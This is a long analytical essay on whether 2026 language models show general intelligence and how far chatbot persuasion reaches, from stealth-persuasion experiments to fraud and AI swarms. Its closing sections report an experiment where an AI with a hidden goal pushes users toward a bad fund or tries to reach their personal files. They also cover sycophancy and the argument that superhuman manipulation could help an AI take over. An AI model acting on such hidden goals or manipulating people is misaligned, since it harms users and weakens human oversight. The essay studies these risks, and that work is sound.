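Johnson describes three tiers into which Chen and colleagues sort such evidence. The first, Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, and GPT-4.5's 73% win rate falls in this tier. The expert tier requires gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues placed the leading models in the first two tiers. Since then, AI has arguably reached the superhuman tier in mathematics, with the Navier–Stokes result and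 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that, according to Faisal, Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

The argument doesn't depend on the third tier, since hardly anyone reaches the second. But reaching a higher tier in one area, like scoring high on an IQ test, is weaker evidence of other abilities in a model than in a person. The case for a model's breadth therefore has to rest on direct evidence in many areas.

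### Four objections that remain partly open

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections. The most familiar is that a model is a "stochastic parrot", which recombines patterns from its training text without understanding them and so must fail on truly new problems. In the comments on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a Leiter Reports post about their article, one commenter argued that models can interpolate between their training examples but can't extrapolate beyond them. The commenter saw no reason to expect original proofs, a prediction that mathematical work in 2026 has refuted. Another commenter replied that the distinction is hard to apply because text can vary in so many ways that almost any new input lies outside the range of the examples.

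A simple training goal doesn't guarantee a simple mechanism. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point by comparing training to evolution, which produced human minds even though its goals are as simple as staying alive and reproducing. The comparison is a reply to some people's view that training a program only to predict the next word rules out anything like thought. Their objection still has some force when it comes to reliability, because many models answer an altered riddle as if it were the famous one, though the best of them usually don't.

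Another objection is that language models have no picture of the world behind the words. Chen and colleagues reply that having a world model only requires the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. GPT-6 Astra meets that standard, at least in small game worlds. In one puzzle game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, ARC Prize let it write its own software, and it wrote programs to find routes, model the patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. But these games have fixed rules, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

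Ali Hasan raised a different difficulty in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion among philosophers at Daily Nous. He thought the reply ignored John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about someone who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages correctly by following a rulebook, without understanding them. The example seriously challenges the view that giving correct answers is all there is to understanding. It doesn't undermine a ranking of conversational skill, because such a ranking measures how good the answers are.

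The third objection is that models have no goals of their own. Chen and colleagues concede this, and that models don't act unprompted, but they compare models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. In the same discussion, Will Conner thought this argument was much too hasty. On a plausible view, a generally intelligent system must form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them flexibly, so the oracle might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent.

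The puzzle games now provide part of what Conner asked for. They have no stated goal, so Astra had to work out what to aim for as well as how to achieve it. But Astra didn't decide to play. There is no evidence of that kind of initiative, and the comparison with an oracle doesn't show that general intelligence is possible without it.

The last of the four objections is that models learn inefficiently, needing vast amounts of text when a child can learn a word from a few examples. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. But general intelligence plausibly includes the ability to learn a new game quickly, and the two masters may differ in that ability even if they play chess equally well. Krakauer cites François Chollet's argument that enough training data can produce skill without any general ability to reason.

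Models now learn quickly in use, even though their training remains enormously wasteful by human standards. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September, Astra needed about half as many actions per level as the median person who completed it. But playing a game doesn't change Astra's weights, so unlike a chess master, it doesn't keep the skill afterward.

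### Does the definition settle the matter in advance?

The definition in the first step may assume the conclusion. If general intelligence means only doing a wide range of tasks well, then a system that does them well has it by definition, and the view that intelligence is something more is ruled out without argument.

Tim Maudlin made a related point at Daily Nous with an imaginary machine that holds a gigantic table of every possible conversation and looks up each reply. It would pass any typed test, and nobody would call it intelligent. The table would have to be absurdly large. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible sequences of just 100 words is

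10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin accepts that such a table is impossible in practice, but says this is irrelevant to a point about concepts. He is right that the example defeats any *definition* of intelligence as behaviour. It does much less damage to the third step of the argument, which treats behaviour as evidence. A program that fits on ordinary computers can't have stored every reply, so something else must explain its performance. Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can be far smaller than the table, but this takes for granted that they are unintelligent.

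He also argues that an inference to the best explanation has to use everything we know. A glance is enough to recognise fruit in a shop, but not if we know that many people make convincing fakes. Similarly, we know that engineers built language models to produce human-like text, so good conversation is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person. This is a fair reason to demand more evidence from models, but not to ignore everything they do.

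In *AI and the human mind*, a letter in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation of what they do. But he says a known mechanism, statistical prediction of the next token, already explains a model's behaviour. He would accept that a model has general intelligence only if this mechanism couldn't fully account for what it does.

This standard is too strict. If neuroscientists one day explained every human sentence by the firing of neurons, we wouldn't conclude that people had never been intelligent. Saying that a model predicts the next token also describes its task without explaining how the network does it. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, told Johnson that researchers still lack a detailed account of how models' abilities emerged.

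The definition does leave an issue unresolved, as Daniel Story pointed out at Daily Nous. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but dismiss the demand for a body as biased towards humans. They note that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. But if controlling a body counts as a cognitive task, their definition includes it. They could explicitly exclude it, but would then have to admit that the list of tasks is partly a choice. The blog post *Turing cycles* objects to the question itself on similar grounds. Human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another.

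### Ten separate scores

*A Definition of AGI* scores each of ten abilities against the standard of a well-educated adult. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of research on mental tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, divided among narrower ones. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and theory of mind, and 1 each for planning and for adapting to unstated rules.

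| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

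The website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two models in August 2026, so the latest published scores are well out of date. GPT-5 lost points for induction and for adapting to unstated rules, but newer models seem much stronger at both, judging by the puzzle games. GPT-5 also got none of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, notes that fixing the ten abilities beforehand prevents anyone from quietly dropping the ones a model fails. It also points out that the scores measure how many areas a system covers but don't require it to transfer its skills to new conditions.

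The total depends heavily on how one combines the scores. *A Definition of AGI* uses a plain average, which lets strengths make up for weaknesses, and itself warns that this can be misleading. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a different measure. To see how much the choice can matter, take a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores, written as fractions, and takes the tenth root:

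(a₁ × a₂ × … × a₁₀)^(1/10)

GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because it scored zero for storing memories. If it scored 1 out of 10 there, the geometric mean would rise to about 49%, while the plain average would rise only from 57% to 58%. Neither figure is the true amount of intelligence, since the average barely reflects a missing ability and the geometric mean depends almost entirely on it.

A score of 100% is also far above what a typical person would get. It represents someone proficient in every tested area, and the sample questions include an integral and the molecular shape of sulfur tetrafluoride. Most adults would lose points on both. Without a score for the median adult, we can't tell whether GPT-5's 57% is above or below what most people would score.

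### One profile, two verdicts

Chen and colleagues can accept nearly every number in the table. Nobody is good at everything, and a blind person who scored zero for visual processing could still be brilliant. At Daily Nous, David Duffy compared models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, which can leave someone unable to recall earlier conversations. He didn't think such people lack general intelligence.

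*A Definition of AGI* compares a mind to an engine, in that its weakest parts hold it back. A system that scored 90% overall but zero for storing memories would be severely limited by a form of amnesia. Long prompts and search tools can hide this problem, but the paper treats them as workarounds.

The puzzle games produce the same split. GPT-6.2 Astra's score fell from 100% to 70.3% when it had only its own notes, according to Faisal, and the score of Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 97.5% to 49.8%. The higher scores show that the models can learn unfamiliar games, and the lower ones show that they lack a proper memory. Which scores to emphasize depends partly on whether "the system" includes the software around the model. A commenter at Leiter Reports complained that people who ask whether "it" is intelligent rarely specify what they mean by "it".

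People have also drawn different conclusions about the same model. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" when the company launched GPT-6 Astra. Bauschard treats this as a claim about history, since Brockman didn't say that OpenAI had measured AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and declined to call Astra AGI despite its near-perfect score.

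In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their letter in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the term. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They think models fall short because models lack persistent goals and depend on people to set up and check their work. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly argues that higher test scores don't show that a system meets all the requirements, because the tests don't cover them all.

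The accusation simplifies the history, because Gary Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which leaves out independent goals. Some of the letter's evidence is also weaker now. Its description of AI's proofs as merely fast recombination of existing techniques predates the major results of 2026. The letter's complaint about human help has held up better, though it applies less to agents that finish a day's work on their own.

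On the evidence, the leading models of late 2026 have general intelligence as Chen and colleagues define it. They probably still fall short of the standard in *A Definition of AGI*, mainly because of memory. These conclusions seem compatible, since someone with severe amnesia can be highly intelligent and still need a great deal of help.

### What matters for conversation

Much of this dispute doesn't affect whether a model converses better than most people. A model doesn't need a body to chat by text, and needing a huge amount of text to learn English doesn't make its conversation worse. Goals matter a little more, because a friend may call after noticing that you sounded odd last week, while an ordinary chatbot waits for you to write.

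Conversing well requires memory when a conversation resumes after a week, and it also requires an understanding of what text leaves out. Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs Leiter Reports, wrote that law professors have found that models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He attributes this to models learning from written judgments, while judges often have decisive reasons that they don't write down. People in ordinary conversations leave out their reasons too, so a model that takes a request for advice at face value may miss unstated reasons that should change its answer.

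Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe another difference that a listener would notice. In an experiment on the reliability of news sources, models and people often reached the same final ratings. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to hedge or withhold judgement, while the models answered confidently even when told the evidence was uncertain. Scoring only the final ratings would have missed this difference, but someone deciding whether to believe a news story needs to know how sure the speaker is. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may hedge more.

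## One system in millions of conversations

A person who sounds too sure of a doubtful news story misleads a few friends, but a popular chatbot with the same habit can mislead people in a very large number of conversations on the same day. Most comparisons between models and people involve one speaker and one listener, so they don't capture this difference. But we can't just multiply the effect of one experimental conversation by the number of users, because most conversations with chatbots are about something else.

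### How many conversations run at once

*ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) cites an interview in which OpenAI's Adam Fry said ChatGPT had grown from one billion to 1.2 billion users in two months. In December, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) also put weekly users at about 1.2 billion, up from more than 900 million in February.

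In mid-2025, ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users sent over 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 29,000 per second, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* still lists this as OpenAI's latest official figure for messages. The current number is probably higher, because ChatGPT has more users now and people use it more as they get used to it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up.

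A short formula converts this into the number of conversations under way at a typical moment:

conversations at once = conversations per day × average length in minutes / 1,440

The 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day. The usage figures don't include the number of conversations or their length, so both are assumptions. If the average conversation has five user messages and lasts ten minutes, 2.5 billion messages make 500 million conversations a day, with about 3.5 million running at once. If messages have grown in line with users since mid-2025, the number running at once is closer to 6 million. If conversations last only four minutes, the 2025 volume gives about 1.4 million. The estimate is rough, but ChatGPT is clearly holding conversations on a scale no human organisation could match.

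The professional canvassers in the 2026 persuasion contest had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. ChatGPT holds 500 million conversations a day, equal to the career totals of 50,000 such canvassers.

A chatbot can answer each person individually while its developer controls what it tells all of them. Broadcasters have reached millions of people for decades, but a television advert can't answer a viewer's objection, and a canvasser can talk to only one household at a time. The company that runs a chatbot gives it standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the model processes before a user's message. By editing that prompt, the company can change millions of conversations at once.

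### From conversations to changed minds

The total influence of a chatbot on some question depends on four things:

total influence = people reached × share who have the relevant conversation × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts

Persuasion experiments mostly measure the third. Political scientists similarly distinguish receiving a message from accepting it, and *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies that distinction to chatbots. People in an experiment receive the message because researchers pay them to take part.

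Outside experiments, few people may want to discuss politics with an AI. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, cites a case in which only 73 of 8,000 people (less than 1%) were willing to do so.

A company could try to avoid this problem through stealth persuasion, slipping its arguments into conversations about other things. In overt persuasion, the conversation is openly about changing someone's view, as it was in the contest against the debaters. Until late 2026 there was little evidence on how well stealth persuasion works when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

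### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service with web search, voice and other features people expect from ChatGPT. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks to get familiar with it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups.

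The chatbot had secret instructions to argue against 1,422 people's existing views of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the conversation had already turned to a topic like jobs, taxes or automation. The other 1,738 people used the same chatbot without these instructions. After eight weeks, 632 of them were due to have one conversation in which a chatbot would openly challenge their view of UBI.

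Velez and colleagues chose UBI partly because it should be easy to bring up and because few Americans have firm opinions about it. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform and everyday money and work topics in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. Even so, only a third of the stealth group had seen UBI mentioned after five weeks. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had seen UBI mentioned. The researchers estimate that reaching this share without the changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

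The table compares the results. Positive numbers mean that people moved towards the side the chatbot argued.

| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude to UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change in support for a UBI of $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

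The overt conversation had about ten times as much effect on attitudes as stealth persuasion did. On the $1,500 proposal, the effect of stealth persuasion can't be distinguished from zero.

The low exposure explains only part of this. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who heard an argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from those people, the effect on each of them was about

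0.034/0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

which is still only a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. The arguments were also much shorter. The sentences that named UBI came to a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation and 212 in an overt one. This fits the evidence from the debaters' contest that models persuade largely by supplying a lot of information, which is hard to do in passing.

More frequent mentions didn't shift people's views more either. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most chances to bring up UBI. The top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, but the two groups' views shifted by about the same amount. Both averages are low, though, so we can't infer much from the experiment about someone who hears the same argument every day.

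The comparison also favours the overt conversation because the researchers measured its effect within minutes, while many people in the stealth group had last heard about UBI days or weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the day before the final survey, the effect on those who heard an argument was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the overt effect. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this as causal, because those people weren't a random group. Still, the result suggests the gap would have been less than tenfold if they had measured both effects after the same delay.

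They cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks later because the stealth effect was so small. We therefore don't know how much of either effect lasted, but a pilot on the same platform provides a hint. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented it favourably to some of them. This moved attitudes by 0.168 SD, and 60% of that effect (0.101 SD) remained three weeks later.

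Some people noticed the stealth persuasion. Compared with the control group, they rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial deterrent, since a company that manipulates its users may lose them. But the differences were only 0.11 to 0.13 SD, and the stealth group didn't use the chatbot detectably less during the eight weeks. They earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, so their continued use doesn't show that ordinary customers would have stayed.

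### What this means for 100 million users

Suppose a company tried both methods on 100 million users. The effect of stealth persuasion is an average over everyone in the stealth group, including the 40% whom it never reached, so multiplying by 60% again would count the missed people twice. One point of 100 million is 1 million people, with an interval from −1.6 million to 3.7 million. The overt conversation would move 21 million if everyone had it. But if only 73 people in 8,000 agree to talk, the result is very different:

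100 million × 0.0091 × 0.21 ≈ 190,000

| Method | Share who have the conversation | People moved at first |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth persuasion | 60% | 1 million, possibly none |
| Overt persuasion, everyone takes part | 100% | 21 million |
| Overt persuasion, volunteers only | 0.9% | 190,000 |

On these estimates, overt persuasion sways more people than stealth persuasion only if at least one user in 21, or about 5%, takes part. The most persuasive method in an experiment could therefore be less effective in practice.

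It isn't obvious that participation would stay below 5%. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis that found that elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026. That is a share of conversations, not of people. If political conversations were spread evenly, someone who had 80 conversations over eight weeks would have a chance of

1 − 0.9949⁸⁰ ≈ 34%

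of discussing the election at least once. In reality a few people probably have many of these conversations and most have none, so the true share is lower. The people who raise politics are also likely to follow it closely and to be harder to persuade. Still, a share of 5% seems quite possible during an election campaign, especially if people start asking chatbots how to vote.

All of these totals overstate what a company seeking a particular outcome could gain, because the chatbot in the experiment argued against whatever each person believed. A company promoting UBI would gain no support by talking to the roughly 60% of the stealth group who already favoured it. If the average effects were the same among the remaining 40 million people, stealth persuasion would gain about 400,000 supporters, and overt conversations with all of them would gain about 8 million. If 15% of the effect lasted,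 as it did after ten months in the debaters' contest, the 8 million would fall to a little over 1 million.

The figure of a million lasting converts assumes that everyone has a long argument about UBI with a chatbot. That would be a lot of people in a close election, but the most realistic of these estimates are in the hundreds of thousands or lower.

### Why one model's biases don't cancel out

The same total influence can also be more dangerous when it all points in one direction. Everyone who gives advice has biases. Suppose 10,000 people each explain pension reform to somebody, and each explanation biases the listener's opinion by a random amount, with an SD of 10 points on a 0–100 scale. If these biases are unrelated, they mostly cancel out and the average opinion hardly moves.

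If all the biases have the same variance σ², and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of n biases is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The second part shrinks as the number of speakers grows, but the first part doesn't. With ρ = 0 and 10,000 speakers, the variance is 100/10,000 = 0.01, so the average bias has an SD of only 0.1 points. With ρ = 1, the speakers' influence is correlated because it comes from the same source, so they all have the same bias and the SD stays at 10 points however many there are.

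Even a weak correlation between speakers' biases makes a large difference. With ρ = 0.1, the SD is about 3.2 points for 10,000 speakers and practically the same for millions, because their biases cancel out no better than those of 1/0.1 = 10 independent speakers.

People in the same country also share biases, because they read the same newspapers, follow the same party leaders and copy one another's opinions, so ρ for them is above zero. A model's biases also vary between conversations, because its reply depends on how the user phrases the question and on what it has stored about the user. Relying on a few models instead of many people probably raises the correlation, but nobody has shown by how much.

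A sycophantic model, which agrees with everyone, pushes left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right. These shifts may cancel out in the national average while making both groups more certain of their views. The formula would miss this harm because it measures movement in the average.

Correlated influence can be good, as when a chatbot correctly tells millions of people that a vaccine is safe. But the chatbot also repeats its mistakes across conversations, and people who compare notes may think they have confirmed an answer when all their answers came from the same system.

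### From Grok's instructions to everyone's prose

The clearest example so far involved Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 it started inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, from baseball to sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. That single change was enough to affect conversations across the platform, whereas a newspaper editor who started making such claims would still have needed reporters and printers to go along with it.

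The incident is also a reason to doubt that such influence would be easy to hide. Users noticed quickly because the claims had nothing to do with their questions and many people were getting them at once. There is no good evidence that the claims persuaded anyone. Grok's insertions were far clumsier than those in the UBI experiment, but even the subtler ones hardly changed people's views. It is difficult for a company to make its chatbot push harder while also hiding its intentions better.

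Biases can also spread without anyone intending it. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported an experiment in *Science Advances* in which 293 people wrote very short stories, some using plot ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with these ideas as better, especially when the writers were less creative. But those stories were also more like one another, so the collection became less varied even though each writer had a good reason to accept the ideas.

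A writing assistant can also influence the opinions of people who think they are only getting help with their wording. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers in a survey afterwards. The researchers had slanted the assistant deliberately and surveyed people straight away, so the experiment doesn't show what years of using an ordinary assistant would do.

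Tomaino began his research by asking whether AI's biases could eventually become ours. He found that people argue back less against an AI, which suggests that they may resist a slanted remark from a chatbot less than they would the same remark from a friend.

### One speaker with many accounts

A chatbot's users at least know they are all talking to the same product, whereas someone who runs many fake accounts makes one speaker look like many people.

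The deception works because agreement between independent people is good evidence. Suppose one stranger's support for a claim should multiply your odds that it is true by 1.5. Ten strangers who made up their minds independently should multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Ten accounts run by one operator should still multiply them by only 1.5. Readers who can't tell the difference will be far too confident, even if no single message is especially persuasive.

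In January 2026, Daniel Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warned in *Science* about "AI swarms" that would use this method. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* describes groups of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal, and vary their style to hide their coordination. The agents could join online communities, watch how people respond and adjust what they post. Older fake accounts were often easy to spot because they copied the same text. Hiring people to write original posts was expensive, but language models remove much of that cost. Schroeder and colleagues worry most about false consensus, in which people adopt a view because everyone around them seems to hold it.

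Their article is a warning based on what the technology can do, and it doesn't measure a swarm's effect on an election. Experiments like Asch's make the mechanism plausible, but a crowd of strangers on a website is much easier to ignore than a group in the same room.

The known operations look much less impressive. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence campaigns that used its models. None of the five campaigns scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli also describes the Midas Project's discovery of hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China, and doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind.

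This evidence covers only the operations that somebody caught, and the most skilful ones are probably the hardest to catch. OpenAI's first report also dates from 2024, before models could run many accounts for long periods with little supervision. But an operation that changed many minds would have to reach many people, which would make it harder to conceal.

Unlabelled AI accounts changed minds in the University of Zurich's secret experiment on Reddit, but the people on that forum had asked strangers to argue with them. A swarm of such accounts on an ordinary social network would first have to get people to read their posts.

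### Where is all the persuasion?

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. According to Tadepalli, experiments now support the first half of that prediction, but there is no sign of such persuasion outside them. His main evidence is the 2026 US midterm elections.

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, about 90% of it on the Republican side. The campaigns acknowledged that the adverts weren't very effective, and Republicans lost badly. A few campaigns also had chatbots text voters. One reported that only 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had changed many minds, the Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls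 underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

The argument from the election result is weak. The Republicans might have lost by more without the adverts. Parties also spend heavily where they are in trouble, so high spending and poor results can go together even when the spending helps. And a polling error reveals persuasion only if the persuasion happened after the last polls. October polls would already have reflected any votes the adverts won in September.

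The evidence also doesn't match the claim, because most of the money paid for adverts, while the experiments that impressed people involved conversations. Nobody has shown that adverts made with AI are unusually persuasive.

The text-message chatbots are a closer match, but even a very persuasive chatbot would have been invisible in the results. Suppose every voter who replied moved as much as people did in the overt UBI conversation. The average effect on everyone contacted would then be

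0.017 × 21 ≈ 0.36 points

If only those who stayed for an hour moved, the effect would be between about 0.04 and 0.07 points. A four-point polling error could easily hide an effect this small in either direction. The election result is therefore consistent both with chatbots being highly persuasive in conversation and with their having no effect.

A modified version of Tadepalli's case still holds, because the 1.7% reply rate explains why persuasive models might have little influence. That rate is also consistent with the 73 willing people out of 8,000. He argues that experiments test persuasion in its easiest form, on people who have volunteered their attention and may not hold their views very strongly, whereas real campaigners must first get people's attention.

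A low reply rate matters less when messages are cheap, though. A campaign that texts 10 million voters would get 170,000 replies at this rate, and 17,000 to 34,000 people who stayed for an hour. If 21% of that smaller group changed their votes, the campaign would gain roughly 3,600 to 7,100 votes. That could decide a very close race, but it wouldn't change the result for a party that was losing badly.

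Simon makes a more careful version of the argument. He accepts that models can persuade people but thinks getting their attention is harder. A chatbot can hold millions of conversations at once, but a campaign still has to find people willing to have them. Simon also cites estimates by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. This saving is useful but not revolutionary, and it may not hold for a large campaign. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports that the same research found traditional methods easier to scale up at present.

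Linch used similar reasoning to place current AI between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. Linch counts attracting attention as part of persuasion, so by this definition a brilliant debater nobody wants to listen to isn't a very good persuader. The contest against debaters didn't test this ability, because the researchers supplied the audience. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as persuasion.

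The lack of visible effects would be strong evidence of weak ability if many capable people had tried to use AI this way and failed. Campaigns and foreign governments have tried, but they had to find an audience first. The companies that run popular chatbots already have one, and apart from the Grok incident there is no clear case of a company using its chatbot to push a political view on its users. The UBI experiment is the best evidence of what would happen if one did. It suggests that a cautious attempt would achieve little, but its prompt was deliberately restrained, most people used the weaker of its two models, and neither model had special training in persuasion.

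A campaign could produce better evidence by choosing at random which voters its chatbot contacted and then comparing them with the rest. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.36 points, it would need about 300,000 voters in each group. Because ballots are secret, it would also have to persuade all of them to say how they voted.

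## Which risks grow, and what could limit them

It takes several steps for persuasive AI to lead to a stolen election, an emptied bank account or a machine that escapes human control by persuading people. The evidence usually covers only the first one or two steps, but warnings often go straight from an experiment to the final outcome.

### Influence for whoever has the best model

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests of persuasion could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI, so that a lobbying firm with better AI might beat a rival that has a stronger case. That would happen only if AI wins such contests, better models are more persuasive, rivals lack access to them, and the advantage carries over from paid participants to voters and officials.

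The first step has good support. In the debaters' contest, 48% of the people who had opposed a stance supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group. The AI's lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

It is less clear that the best model gives its owner much of an edge over other AI users. In the *Science* experiments, a good prompt increased persuasion more than using ten times as much computing in pre-training did, so a group that can afford only last year's model may lose little persuasive power. The idea that these results carry over to real campaigns is mostly an assumption, because campaigns have trouble getting anyone to reply.

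Cheaper advocacy would help small groups gain ground on large ones, as some people expect, only if the small groups couldn't campaign at all before, perhaps because they had nobody to train and manage canvassers. Otherwise, the ratio between the numbers of people they can persuade stays the same. If AI cuts the cost of persuading a voter from $100 to between $48 and $75, as Chen and colleagues estimated, a tenants' association with $5,000 could persuade 67 to 104 people instead of 50, and a national campaign with $5 million could persuade 67,000 to 104,000 instead of 50,000.

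The concern about concentrated influence applies more to the few AI companies that run popular chatbots than to rich campaigns. These companies are better placed to influence users than any customer is, because no rival can join the conversations. Cautious nudging achieved little in the eight-week stealth experiment, but a company also decides how its chatbot answers people who ask directly about politics.

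### Fraud without a call centre

A swindler has to find someone who replies, win their trust, get the money and keep it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a shortage of human workers has historically limited scams, and AI could remove that limit. A simple formula shows why this matters:

break-even success rate = cost per conversation / money gained per success

Suppose a long conversation costs a fraudster $5 in wages, and a successful fraud brings in $500. At least one conversation in 100 must succeed for the fraudster to break even. If a model can hold the conversation for 5 cents, one in 10,000 is enough. Low reply rates therefore protect individuals from fraud much less than they protect a national election from a chatbot campaign, which has to persuade many voters.

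Experiments support the claim that a chatbot can steer someone's decision. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make four decisions with help from an AI, which had a hidden goal in two of them. As an investment broker, for example, it pushed a poor fund that paid it a high fee. As a coding assistant, it tried to get access to all the user's personal files. Without protection, people made the choice that served the AI's hidden goal 65.4% of the time.

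Some of them would have done so anyway, because there were only three funds and two job candidates to choose from. The AI's effect was therefore smaller than 65 points. The participants also weren't risking their savings. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise concluded from a randomised experiment with 233 people that AI can manipulate decisions about purchases and personal conflicts.

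Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk to the AI, while a real swindler first has to get a stranger to talk. The AI Security Institute lists reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers, and of extremists using it to expand recruitment. It says these cases don't show how well the methods work. A bank can also still stop a swindler by blocking the transfer, however little the AI conversation costs.

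### A system that gets people to act for it

An AI system could also use persuasion to serve its own aims. Tadepalli describes the worry that an AI that can't yet act in the world on its own might convince people to act for it. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, argues that this should be one of the main concerns in AI safety.

Linch argues that AI's ability to manipulate people is within the human range today but could go well beyond the best humans, and is reasonably likely to do so soon. For Linch, a superhuman system would be something like one substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, not one that can hypnotise people. Linch thinks superhuman manipulation would be a key capability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover. Even without a takeover, it could spread false beliefs just when people need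 to manage advanced AI well, or lock in preferences that people would have dropped after more thought. Linch therefore wants much more work on countering it.

The case depends on a forecast, since Linch concedes that current models are still within the human range. Linch also now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI fully automates AI research.

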